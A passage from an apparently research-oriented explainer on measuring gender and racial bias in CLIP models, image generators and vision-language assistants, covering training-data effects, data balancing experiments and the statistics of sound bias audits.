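A word's meaning can also differ between the training captions and the generated images. LAION captions containing "president" mention the presidents of a cricket board and a local business association, whereas Stable Diffusion draws someone resembling a US head of state. To correct for such differences, the researchers used a language model to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. They also combined this with removing gendered captions. Finally, they used the original training captions as prompts.

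| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure is misleadingly low, since most of those prompts state the person's gender and the model follows that instruction about 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is fairer, and it is still less than a sixth of the original.

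The amplification that remains with ordinary prompts depends on their wording. After both corrections, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the remainder, which might come from further differences in wording or from the CLIP text network.

These corrections are convincing as an account of how the model learns, but they don't help the person who types "engineer" and gets one woman in ten, when a quarter of the engineers in the training images were women. That user sees an exaggerated imbalance whatever its cause. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Developers could rewrite the captions to mention gender equally often for men and women, which would make the model less likely to associate "engineer" on its own with men.

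### More data and the label "criminal"

Another way to study the influence of data is to compare models of the same design trained on different datasets. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 CLIP-type models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains and collects such models. Some were trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B, which is roughly five times larger. The test images were portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. For each portrait, the model chose among eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but the first came from OpenAI's bias test for CLIP.

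The table gives the percentage of men's portraits that the models labelled "criminal", first for LAION-400M and then for LAION-2B.

| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (150 million parameters) | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B-32 (151 million) | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (428 million) | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

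When trained on more data, the two smaller designs used "criminal" less often, while the large one used it far more often. The paper's main warning is about the large design, since developers tend to move towards bigger models and datasets. But the evidence for this increase comes from a single large model trained on LAION-2B. The 14 models also include near-duplicates saved one step apart in the same training run, and only three designs can be compared across the two datasets.

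The list of labels explains much of the rise. The models hardly ever chose "thief" or the animal labels, so in practice they were choosing between "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". When the large model was trained on more data, "suspicious person" fell by 65 percentage points for Black men, which offset almost the whole increase in "criminal", and "human being" rose by one point. For Latino men, "suspicious person" fell by 75 points and "human being" rose by six.

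The results look very different if "criminal" and "suspicious person" count as one hostile category. The large model's treatment of Black men barely changed, Asian men gained 50 points for "human being", and White women lost 56. A conclusion that depends on whether two near-synonyms are separate options is fragile, although "criminal" is arguably the worse label because it asserts guilt. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels or another sentence template could easily reverse the results, but they argue that their choices were the standard ones and that a harmful effect appeared anyway.

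The ranking of the groups is more consistent than the trend. Regardless of dataset size, Black men had the highest "criminal" rate among men, and Black women had the highest among women, in all six combinations of design and dataset.

Besides being larger, LAION-2B has a looser CLIP filter and a higher rate of hateful captions than LAION-400M. The models trained on it also trained for longer. Judging by the names of the saved models, the large LAION-2B model processed 32 billion pairs, counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for its LAION-400M counterpart. So even a reliable difference between the models would not show that dataset size caused it.

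### Size or composition?

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, used other labels and photographs to test OpenCLIP models trained on the same two datasets. They measured skew as the relative gap between the rates at which two groups receive a label. If a model gives crime labels to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. They averaged this over all pairs of racial groups, for a balanced set of portraits from FairFace and for PATA, which shows people in settings such as offices and laboratories.

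| Racial skew in crime labels, LAION-400M → LAION-2B | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.64 → 1.30 | 0.69 → 1.34 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.76 → 4.02 | 2.18 → 4.64 |

The skew rose in three of the four comparisons, including both of those for the larger model. This gives some support to Birhane and colleagues, but the models now gave crime labels to only 3 to 8% of the images, whereas "criminal" had reached 99% for one group in the earlier test. The absolute rate evidently depends far more on the labels and photographs than on the dataset. Low rates also make the skew unstable. If 5% of one group and 1% of another get a crime label, the skew is 4, but if the second figure is 2%, the skew is 1.5.

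Al Sahili and colleagues also compared LAION-400M with OpenAI's private dataset of about the same size. They conclude that the source of the data matters most, and that LAION reduces gender skew but increases racial skew. Their figures for crime labels mostly show the opposite, with LAION having lower racial skew in three of the four comparisons and higher gender skew in three of the four. The source clearly makes a difference, but these figures don't establish which is better.

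Testing more models makes it easier to separate the factors. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used a standardised difference, much like d, to measure whether images and words for one group, such as young people, were closer to pleasant concepts than those for another, such as old people. The family of datasets a model was trained on predicted its bias, but its size, design and number of training pairs did not.

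Models trained on Conceptual 12M had the least bias. Bias scores were 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION and 0.61 higher for those trained on DFN, a family of datasets that a neural network selected for quality. Ghate and colleagues suggest that replacing names with a generic word in Conceptual 12M may have helped. They also attribute bias to quality filters that ignore how groups are represented.

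That is plausible, but the analysis pools tests about people with tests of whether the model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. A model that learns more from its data should score higher on the flower and instrument tests. Across the models, higher scores on these tests went with better general performance, whereas most of the tests about race and age showed no clear relationship with it. Some of DFN's higher "bias" may therefore just mean that its models learned ordinary associations better. The regression also provides little evidence about the effect of size for Conceptual 12M, which comes in only one size.

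Models trained on filtered data do better on another measure. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond celebrities are men, and a model that associates blond hair with women will misclassify those men. Each model's score was therefore its accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour it handled worst. The score averaged 81.1% for models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and 52.7% for those trained on a similar number of pairs from the unfiltered CommonPool, although the models differed in other ways too.

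Larger datasets were also associated with better scores (a rank correlation of 0.57). Larger models did not help when Sarridis and colleagues held everything else constant. Accuracy for the worst group fell in 16 of 26 comparisons, and the average change across all 26 was a drop of 0.56 points.

These results are compatible, because a model can become more accurate for blond men while also learning more firmly which groups people speak well of. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* shows the same tension in 43 CLIP models. Only models trained on the largest dataset made judgements resembling human prejudices about traits a face cannot reveal, such as trustworthiness. More data seems to reduce crude errors but add subtler stereotypes, so whether scale increases bias depends on the kind of bias being measured.

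### Changing the data and training again

All these comparisons use finished models, which differ in dataset, filter and length of training all at once. Testing causation requires deliberately changing the data and training again. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *CLIP the Bias* with more than 150 models, using WebLI, a private Google dataset.

They aimed to balance both the overall numbers of men and women and the numbers within each occupation. Their algorithm gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. Let s be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let y be 1 if the pair shows a given occupation and 0 if not. With a target of half women, the weights have to bring two averages close to zero:

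mean of q(s − 0.5) ≈ 0 and mean of q(s − 0.5)y ≈ 0

If a dataset has 100 pictures of pilots, 80 of men and 20 of women, and the algorithm keeps them all, the sum for pilots is 80 × (−0.5) + 20 × 0.5 = −30. If it keeps a quarter of the pictures of men and all 20 of women, the sum is 20 × (−0.5) + 20 × 0.5 = 0, and the association is gone. In WebLI, the researchers could satisfy the constraints while keeping about 90% of the data.

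Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias in the trained models. The baseline models tended to rate "man" as more likely than "woman" even for pictures unrelated to gender, and balancing weakened this preference. It also narrowed the gap between how strongly the models linked occupations to photographs of men and to photographs of women. Since the researchers had changed only the data, this is direct evidence that the mix of people in a dataset causes part of a model's bias.

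The effect was far from complete. In a later experiment, the researchers trained SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, on 10 billion examples from a cleaner version of the data. They showed it one image of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. If it picked the man 60% of the time and the woman 40%, the gap would be 20 points. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation in each of three collections of test images.

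| Test images | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

One likely reason for the remaining gap is indirect association. Even if "pilot" appears no more often with men than with women, a model may still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear more often with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore also tried to balance a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. This made the models more neutral in general but worked less well for occupations than balancing occupations alone, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once. The SigLIP data was balanced using the longer list, so the simpler method might have reduced the gaps further. Errors in the automatic labels for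 gender and occupation would also leave some of the original association in the data.

The timing of the change also matters. When the models were trained on balanced data only in the last tenth of training, their general preference for "man" nearly disappeared, and it came back just as quickly if the last tenth was unbalanced. Associations with occupations changed gradually, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data. A developer can therefore mostly remove the general preference with a short period of balanced data at the end, but has to balance the data from the start to weaken occupational stereotypes as much as possible.

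Balancing the data doesn't have to make a model worse. In the first experiments, it improved object classification but harmed searches that match images to captions, because the balanced data contained fewer people. With the cleaner data and SigLIP, both improved slightly. The models could still tell men from women, so losing that ability does not explain why they became less biased.

The 12 to 28% reduction can't be subtracted from Girrbach and colleagues' 60 to 70%, because the figures come from different models and datasets and measure different things. The first is a change in the worst gap, while the second is a share of variation between words. The experiment does rule out the idea that removing the direct counts from a dataset would remove a matching share of the bias. None of these studies includes a comparable experiment for race, so the causal evidence is limited to gender.

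### From CLIP to the systems built on it

Most people who use CLIP do so through an assistant or captioning tool that contains its image network, so it matters whether a less biased CLIP leads to a less biased assistant. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent sign that it does.

One study measured how unequally 29 CLIP models matched images to their captions for men and women, and for people with lighter and darker skin, using the people labelled in PHASE. When it repeated the measurement within groups of images with similar content, the ranking of the models changed. A model that was the fourth least biased by gender on the whole collection was the most biased on pictures with guitars. The ranking for watermarked images resembled the overall one (a correlation of 0.59 for gender), but for sports pictures the correlation was −0.01. An auditor who tests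 CLIP models on one kind of photograph could therefore choose the wrong model for another.

Ramos and colleagues then chose ten of the models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only a small network between the two, using the same data each time. They then measured bias in the combined systems' captions and answers. Most of the 28 correlations between bias before and after this step were weak, and the strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. When a CLIP model performed better on lighter-skinned people, the combined system did not reliably do the same.

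Ramos and colleagues think this happens because the systems converge. Since Phi-3 stays fixed, each connecting network has to learn to turn CLIP's output into a form Phi-3 can use. To measure the convergence, they compared how the models arrange the same set of images, on a scale where 1 means the arrangements are identical. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it, so the models could differ only slightly in bias.

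The study's evidence does not justify its conclusion that bias in the original CLIP is largely irrelevant to the finished system. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. More importantly, all the CLIP models came from one project that had trained them on subsets of LAION. If they shared a stereotype from that data, every assistant could inherit it equally, and the correlation would not detect it because it depends on differences between models. To test for that, researchers would need to build the same assistant on CLIP models trained with and without balanced data. Until they do, the practical advice is to test the finished assistant, because a good score for its CLIP model does not guarantee that the assistant will also score well.

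## How does a finding about the data become a test of a model?

An auditor turns a pattern in the data into a prediction about what a model will do, then runs a test that could prove the prediction wrong. The test needs controls, because a model that matches "thief" with one group may match every unpleasant word with that group. It also needs nearly 400 images per group to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

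### One prediction for three kinds of model

In LAION-400M, Middle Eastern people's share of the images with crime words in the caption is about three times their share of the whole dataset. An auditor could predict from this that a model trained on the dataset will link crime words more strongly with Middle Eastern men than with White men, and that this gap will be wider for crime words than for other unpleasant words. The prediction specifies which groups to compare and which should have the stronger link, so a test result can contradict it. The table shows one way to test it on each kind of model.

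| | Image-text matching model | Image generator | Vision-language assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Portraits of men and the text "a photo of a thief" | The prompt "a photo of a thief" | Pictures of a man opening a window from outside |
| Outcome | How well the text fits each portrait | Who appears in the pictures | Whether the answer is "burglar" or "home-owner" |
| Comparison | Portraits of Middle Eastern and White men | Shares of Middle Eastern and White men | Matching pictures of Middle Eastern and White men |
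| Reference | Equal average scores | Each group's share for "a photo of a man" | Equal rates of "burglar" |
| Control | "a photo of a tired man" | "a photo of a tired man" | "Is this man tired or rested?" |

The generator test, like the audit, starts from a crime word and looks at who appears in the pictures. The other two tests start from a person and measure how readily the model applies a crime word. The two directions can give very different results. If Middle Eastern men were 2% of the pictures for "a man" and 6% for "a thief", the prediction would hold, although most of the thieves pictured might still be White men.

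Girrbach and colleagues ran a simple version of the matching test for gender. In CLIP, every crime word except "felony" was closer to images of men than to images of women, as expected from the captions. Most of the 42 personality traits they tried were also closer to images of men, so some of the result for crime words may come from a general lean towards men. This is why the control matters. They found only weak support for a finer prediction, that the words most skewed towards men in the captions would also be the most skewed in CLIP, and they attribute this to the small number of words.

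### Label lists and visible traits

With a matching model, the list of labels can decide the result. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), OpenAI's own test, added crime and animal labels to the race and gender categories of FairFace. The model gave a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. People aged 20 or under got a crime label more often than older people until the testers added the label "child". Birhane and colleagues reused the added labels with "human being" as the only neutral one, and OpenAI's model chose a hostile label for nearly 87% of the portraits. The photographs were different too, but with only one harmless label out of eight, the model had little chance of doing well.

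Forced choices also exaggerate small differences. CLIP's similarity scores s become probabilities through the formula

pⱼ = exp(100 sⱼ) / Σ exp(100 sₖ)

so a label that scores 0.03 higher than another gets e³ ≈ 20 times its probability. An auditor can avoid this by comparing the scores directly. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, used the same kind of standardised difference as Girrbach and colleagues, with one racial group compared against everyone else in FairFace. In a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern people, which means that their faces were about one standard deviation closer to the word than other faces were. The highest-scoring crime word was "felon" for Black people (0.37) and "psychopath" for White people (0.32). This fits the prediction, but each figure is the largest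 from a list of words, and a fair test would average over a list chosen beforehand.

When testing a generator, the auditor also has to check that the trait is visible in a picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three prompts for each scene: one leaves a trait open, one names the stereotypical trait and one names its opposite. If the generator can draw the trait and the labelling software can recognise it, both explicit prompts should succeed. For disability, nationality, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, both succeeded at most 12% of the time with the generator Qwen-Image, so a low rate of stereotypes in those categories is no evidence of fairness. In the crime test, the equivalent check is to request "a Middle Eastern thief" and "a White thief" and see whether the classifier labels the resulting pictures correctly.

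### Choosing what to count in an assistant's answers

In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) tested four assistants on ten scenes that could look criminal or innocent, such as a person in a ski mask. For each scene, they made matching pictures of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They decided beforehand that an unbiased assistant would either decline to choose, choose at random, or rely on clothes and surroundings and so give the same answers for all four people.

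Direct questions such as "skier or robber?" revealed no significant difference in how any of the assistants treated Black and white people. Requests for descriptions and stories about the same pictures revealed clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenes. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four assistants used crime words about the Black man, three did about the white man, and none did about the white woman. An auditor who had asked only the direct questions would have missed this. The open-ended results are harder to judge, though, since it isn't obvious that an unbiased story should ignore a character's race.

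Neutral wording in an answer can hide an association. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that assistants usually write "a person" when a worker's gender is not visible, while their internal representations still lean towards one gender. This matters if another system, such as an image search engine, uses those representations directly.

Counting crime words in free text again raises the problem of words with several meanings. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) dealt with it by counting demeaning words in captions in three ways. The lowest count includes a word only if all its dictionary meanings are demeaning, the middle count if its most common meaning is, and the highest if any meaning is. In 14,560 machine-written captions, the counts were 7, 28 and 613. By the same method,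 "battery" would enter only the highest count of crime words. If the groups differ in the highest count but not in the lowest, someone has to read the answers to see whether the words refer to crime.

### Everyday and adversarial prompts

Auditors can estimate how often users encounter a bias by testing a model with everyday prompts sampled from real requests, and they can use adversarial prompts, chosen to provoke the bias, to see whether it can occur at all. For example, a generator might draw a Middle Eastern man for 90% of prompts about hijackers. If only one request in 100,000 mentions a hijacker, few users will see the result, but it would still matter to a newspaper that illustrates stories about terrorism.

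Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, match the prompts to the auditor's aim:

| Aim | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Test specific concepts under controlled conditions | A small set written by hand |
| Check a bias that earlier studies found | Those studies' prompts, such as a list of about 300 professions |
| Put numbers on a qualitative study | Prompts that extend its findings |
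| Audit a collection of human preferences | Real users' prompts, with the images they preferred |
| Audit artificial training images | The category names that produced them |

To test the prediction about crime, the auditor would use the hand-written set of prompts. To estimate how often users encounter the bias, the auditor would need real requests, which are often longer than "a photo of a thief". *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) criticises tests that use only short occupation prompts, because they miss how bias changes as prompts become more complex.

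An auditor should never report a rate from adversarial prompts as if it came from everyday ones. Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 recorded stereotypes and kept the 1,831 (39%) whose open prompts produced pictures leaning towards the stereotype. Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of its pictures for those selected prompts. Some prompts were probably selected by chance. When Dai and colleagues generated new pictures for 300 of them, 61.2% leaned towards the stereotype again, compared with 8.7% of 300 rejected prompts. Automated searches for biased prompts, such as *MineTheGap* (2025), need the same check on new pictures.

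### Counting concepts in generated images

A classifier that labels only ethnicity would miss other differences, such as handcuffs or weapons that appear mostly with one group. Abdel Magid and colleagues instead count everything that an object detector can name. They take N prompts, generate K images for each, and run a detector that lists the concepts in every image ("man", "beard", "jacket") and usually draws a box around each one. The frequency of a concept c is

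P(c) = (number of images that contain c) / (N × K)

With ten crime prompts and 20 images for each, a beard in 60 of the 200 images gives P = 0.3. Co-occurrence is the same calculation for two concepts in one image, such as "beard" and "handcuffs". To see whether a concept depends on the prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues divide the standard deviation of its frequency across prompts by its overall frequency:

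CV(c) = σ / P(c)

If beards appear in 30% of the images for each of ten prompts, CV is 0. If they appear in 60% of the images for five prompts and in none for the other five, σ is 0.3 and CV is 1, so the auditor should look at what the five prompts that produced beards have in common.

The method can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. Abdel Magid and colleagues requested photos of young, middle-aged and old people jogging, sprinting and running. Women appeared in roughly 60% of the jogging images, and men in about 80% of the running images. The counts still need a control, since beards in 30% of pictures of thieves do not show a link between beards and thieves if 30% of pictures of "a man" also have them.

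The results also depend on the detector. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on the same images and got different lists of concepts. When they repeated an earlier study of professions, they found women in 19.6% of the images, compared with 31.6% in the original, probably because many images showed no detectable person. The auditor should decide beforehand how to treat images without people.

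### How many images does a test need?

With 100 images and a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100) ≈ 0.098, or ±9.8 percentage points. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used 100 images for each of 80 combinations of occupation and generator. In 16 of them, the share of men was too close to half to tell which gender the generator produces more often. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) used 400 images for each prompt, such as "a person, photorealistic", which halves the margin to ±4.9 points.

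Comparing two groups takes more images because both shares are uncertain. Suppose an assistant answers "burglar" for 50% of the pictures of White men and 60% of those of Middle Eastern men. For an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

pictures. With only 100 per group, the chance of detecting it is about 30%. Fraser and Kiritchenko had 60 answers per group in their direct questions about crime, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 25 points if each answer were an independent two-way choice. Matching the pictures makes the comparison more precise, but the 60 answers were three repeats for each of 20 pictures. Their finding of no difference therefore leaves room for a fairly large bias.

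Repeats and paraphrases add less information than new scenes do. If m images share a prompt and have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gets its 100 images from five prompts with 20 images each. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce them to about 34, and the margin for prompts in general would grow from ±9.8 to about ±17 points. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of language models' judgements, 8,387 observations on 63 items were worth about 870.

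A simple solution is to average the results within each scene and treat the scene as the unit. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts that paraphrase 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging within 1,410 clusters left its main gap almost unchanged (0.80 instead of 0.82), and the gap for control prompts was −0.01. When money is limited, it is usually better to add new scenes than more pictures of old ones. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) found that its comparisons between generators held with 74 subjects, but some significant differences disappeared with fewer.

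### Many words and many groups

At the 5% level, each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. An auditor who tests 20 crime words on an unbiased model will therefore probably find at least one that appears to show bias.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead aims to keep false alarms below an average of 5% of the reported findings. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

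pₖ ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.0095 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. The fourth value is the last to pass, so the first four count as findings, even though the third misses its own threshold. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

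Testing intersectional groups multiplies the number of pictures needed. Two genders and seven racial categories make 14 groups, so 385 pictures per group comes to 5,390. Comparing White men with each of the other 13 groups, with a Bonferroni correction, raises the requirement to about 680 pictures per group, or roughly 9,500 in total. Dividing each group into three age bands would triple that total before any further correction.

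A further problem with testing generators is that the auditor can't choose who appears. If Black women appear in 2% of the pictures for an open prompt, collecting 385 pictures of them takes about 19,000 attempts. *EmergencyBias* (2026) therefore adds prompts that name rare groups, using the same template as the open prompts. It then assigns people to groups by how they look in the picture, since the generator may not have followed the prompt.

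### What to fix in advance and what to hold back

Before generating any pictures, the auditor should write down the prediction, the main outcome, the word list, how many pictures to generate and the rule for excluding any. Without such a plan, an auditor can keep trying words and groups until one gives a striking result. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares methods for improving image generators, registered its main test and limited a planned second check by human raters to three ways of dividing up the results.

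A test also needs a rule for handling refusals. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' open prompts, mostly those about race, religion or profession. Leaving these out could make the generator look better or worse than it is. Testers should therefore report refusal rates separately for each group or prompt type, as Fraser and Kiritchenko did for the assistants they tested.

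The plan should also state which result would refute the prediction. A non-significant difference would not, because a small test could easily miss a real difference. Suppose the auditor considers a difference below ten points too small to matter. With 385 pictures per group and rates near 50%, an observed difference of one point has a 95% interval from about −6 to +8. That rules out a ten-point bias in the predicted direction, so the prediction fails for this model and these scenes. The crime words are still in the captions, but the test gave no sign that the model learned to treat the two groups very differently because of them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which found no such bias, recommends always reporting the smallest effect that a test could detect. It also calls its own results exploratory, because its hypotheses were formed after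 the first results.

Some prompts should stay secret, since a developer who knows them can fix those cases and little else. Experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest how large this effect could be. The team tried to make Qwen-Image less stereotyped by rewriting prompts or adjusting the generator's internal representation of them. A combined score for bias and accuracy improved by up to 9.5 points when the method received the exact stereotype behind each prompt, but by at most 2.9 when it had to find the relevant stereotype in a database. An auditor could write 200 scenes, publish a random half and test on both halves. If a new model improved only on the published half, its developer had probably fixed those scenes without reducing the bias more generally. The secret half has to be replaced from time to time, because a company that runs a model sees every prompt sent to it.

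### Starting from data or from known stereotypes

A test derived from data starts with a measured association, like the one between crime words and Middle Eastern people. It can reveal links that no one had thought of, and it checks whether a model learned a particular pattern from its training set. But it requires an open dataset, and many of the strongest associations in a dataset are harmless, such as the one between South Asian men and cricket.

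A test derived from known stereotypes works on any model, including those with secret training data, and it concentrates on associations that people recognise as stereotypes. In a sample of 100 from Dai and colleagues' collection, raters confirmed the stereotype in 75.9% of their judgements. However, lists of stereotypes reflect the perspectives of the people who make them. Hamidieh and colleagues drew their 374 words from earlier studies and suggestions by GPT-3.5, and they acknowledge a Western focus. A low score could mean that the model is fair or that the list omits the stereotypes the model has learned.

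The two approaches overlap. Girrbach and colleagues built their list of 63 crime words by expanding Hamidieh and colleagues' list, so even the crime finding in LAION-400M began with a known stereotype. Hamidieh and colleagues also traced some of their results back to the data. In LAION-400M captions that contain "nurse" and a gendered pronoun, 69% of the pronouns were female, compared with 25.8% for "CEO". They also compared every group on every word and found an association they had not seen reported before. More than half of the 100 faces that the LAION-2B model matched most closely with "homemaker" were of Indian women. They could not trace that result to the captions by counting pronouns, because pronouns don't indicate race.

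## How are image generators tested for stereotyped output?

The standard test of an image generator uses prompts that name an occupation but no gender or race, such as "a photo of a surgeon". The tester generates many images for each occupation, labels the people in them, and compares each group's share with one half or with workforce statistics. Such tests usually find that men and White people are overrepresented, but the size of the excess depends heavily on the prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 53% of the images showed men for one list of occupation prompts and 77% did for another.

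### The early form of the test

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion on 146 occupations from US labour statistics. They used a captioning model to describe each image and counted the gendered words in the captions. They chose not to label faces because an invented person has no true gender or ethnicity. Words for women made up 38.0% of the gendered words for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5% for version 2 and 20.0% for DALL·E 2, while women made up 47.0% of the workforce. The results depend on the captioning model, which may itself apply stereotypes, for example by describing anyone in a hard hat as a man.

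Their second method used reference images. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts covering every combination of gender and ethnicity, and sorted them into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then assigned each occupation picture to a cluster. Two-fifths fell into a single one, made up mostly of pictures from prompts for White men or for people of unstated gender. To compare the results with the workforce, they ranked the occupations by women's share of US workers and divided them into fifths.

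| Occupations | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The last three columns give the share of pictures in clusters associated with the word "woman". For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share is close to women's share of the workforce in the most segregated occupations but well below it in the mixed ones, a difference that an average would hide. But the clusters reflect how the generators depict "a woman", so a picture of a woman engineer with short hair and a helmet could easily be assigned to a cluster associated with men.

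Later testers have mostly gone back to labelling people directly. The gender result was similar under a different method, at least for Stable Diffusion 2. Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated the study on version 2.1 with an object detector and found 28.4% women, close to the 31.1% that Luccioni and colleagues had obtained with a question-answering model.

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, from September 2026, applies the same test to four successive versions of one generator. It covers ten occupations traditionally held by men and ten by women. The researchers put each occupation into five prompt templates, such as "a headshot of a nurse", and generated 20 images per prompt with each version, for a total of 8,000. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the images as showing men.

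Women make up, on average, almost exactly half the US workforce across these 20 occupations, so comparing the overall result with equal shares or with workforce data leads to the same conclusion. The two benchmarks differ for individual occupations, so the choice between them affects which version looks fairest.

| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all occupations | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
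| Women's average shortfall against the workforce, in points | 27.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Average distance from equal shares, in points | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| White people | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

SD 3 Medium generates the fewest images of men and comes closest to the workforce's gender balance, but it is no closer to equal shares than SD 1.5, a model three generations older. Nearly all of its improvement over SDXL came in traditionally female occupations, where men fell from 65.5% to 45.2% of the images. In traditionally male occupations, judging by the totals, men made up about 95% of the images in both versions. The share of men among pilots rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98%. SD 3 Medium defaults to men less often, but it still divides occupations sharply by gender. Whether that is progress depends on whether the aim is to match the workforce or to avoid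 stereotypes.

Other prompt lists give different levels of stereotyped output for the same models. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) used a curated list of occupations and a set of prompts written by a language model.

| Men in the images | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 or 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Newer Is Not Fairer* | 77% | 77% | 81% | 70% (version 3) |
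| Curated occupations | 53% | 66% | 61% | not tested |
| Prompts by a language model | 69% | 68% | 73% | 51% (version 3.5) |

SDXL has a higher figure than SD 1.5 in all three lists, and the figure drops after SDXL in both lists that include a later version. The direction of the trend is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for any one version is not. Figures from different studies cannot be compared to show that one generator is fairer than another.

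### Weak points in the measurements

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one reviewer checked DeepFace's labels on 50 images and agreed with 48. With so few images, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Even if 14% of all the images were women wrongly labelled as men, men would still make up 62%, so the main result would hold. The paper's more striking claim, that men are 57.6% of the images even for traditionally female occupations, would not hold with an error of that size. DeepFace had also found many more men than FairFace did on the same faces from LAION-5B, so it may be biased towards labelling people as men. The researchers also used a setting that makes DeepFace give a label even when it finds no face.

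The paper gives a 95% interval of 75.1 to 78.7% for the 76.4% estimate. The simple binomial formula gives 75.5 to 77.3%, a margin of about 0.9 points on either side. The printed interval is almost twice as wide and is not centred on the estimate, and the paper doesn't describe a method that would produce it. A wider interval would make sense because pictures from the same prompt resemble each other, but readers can't tell whether the researchers allowed for this or made a mistake.

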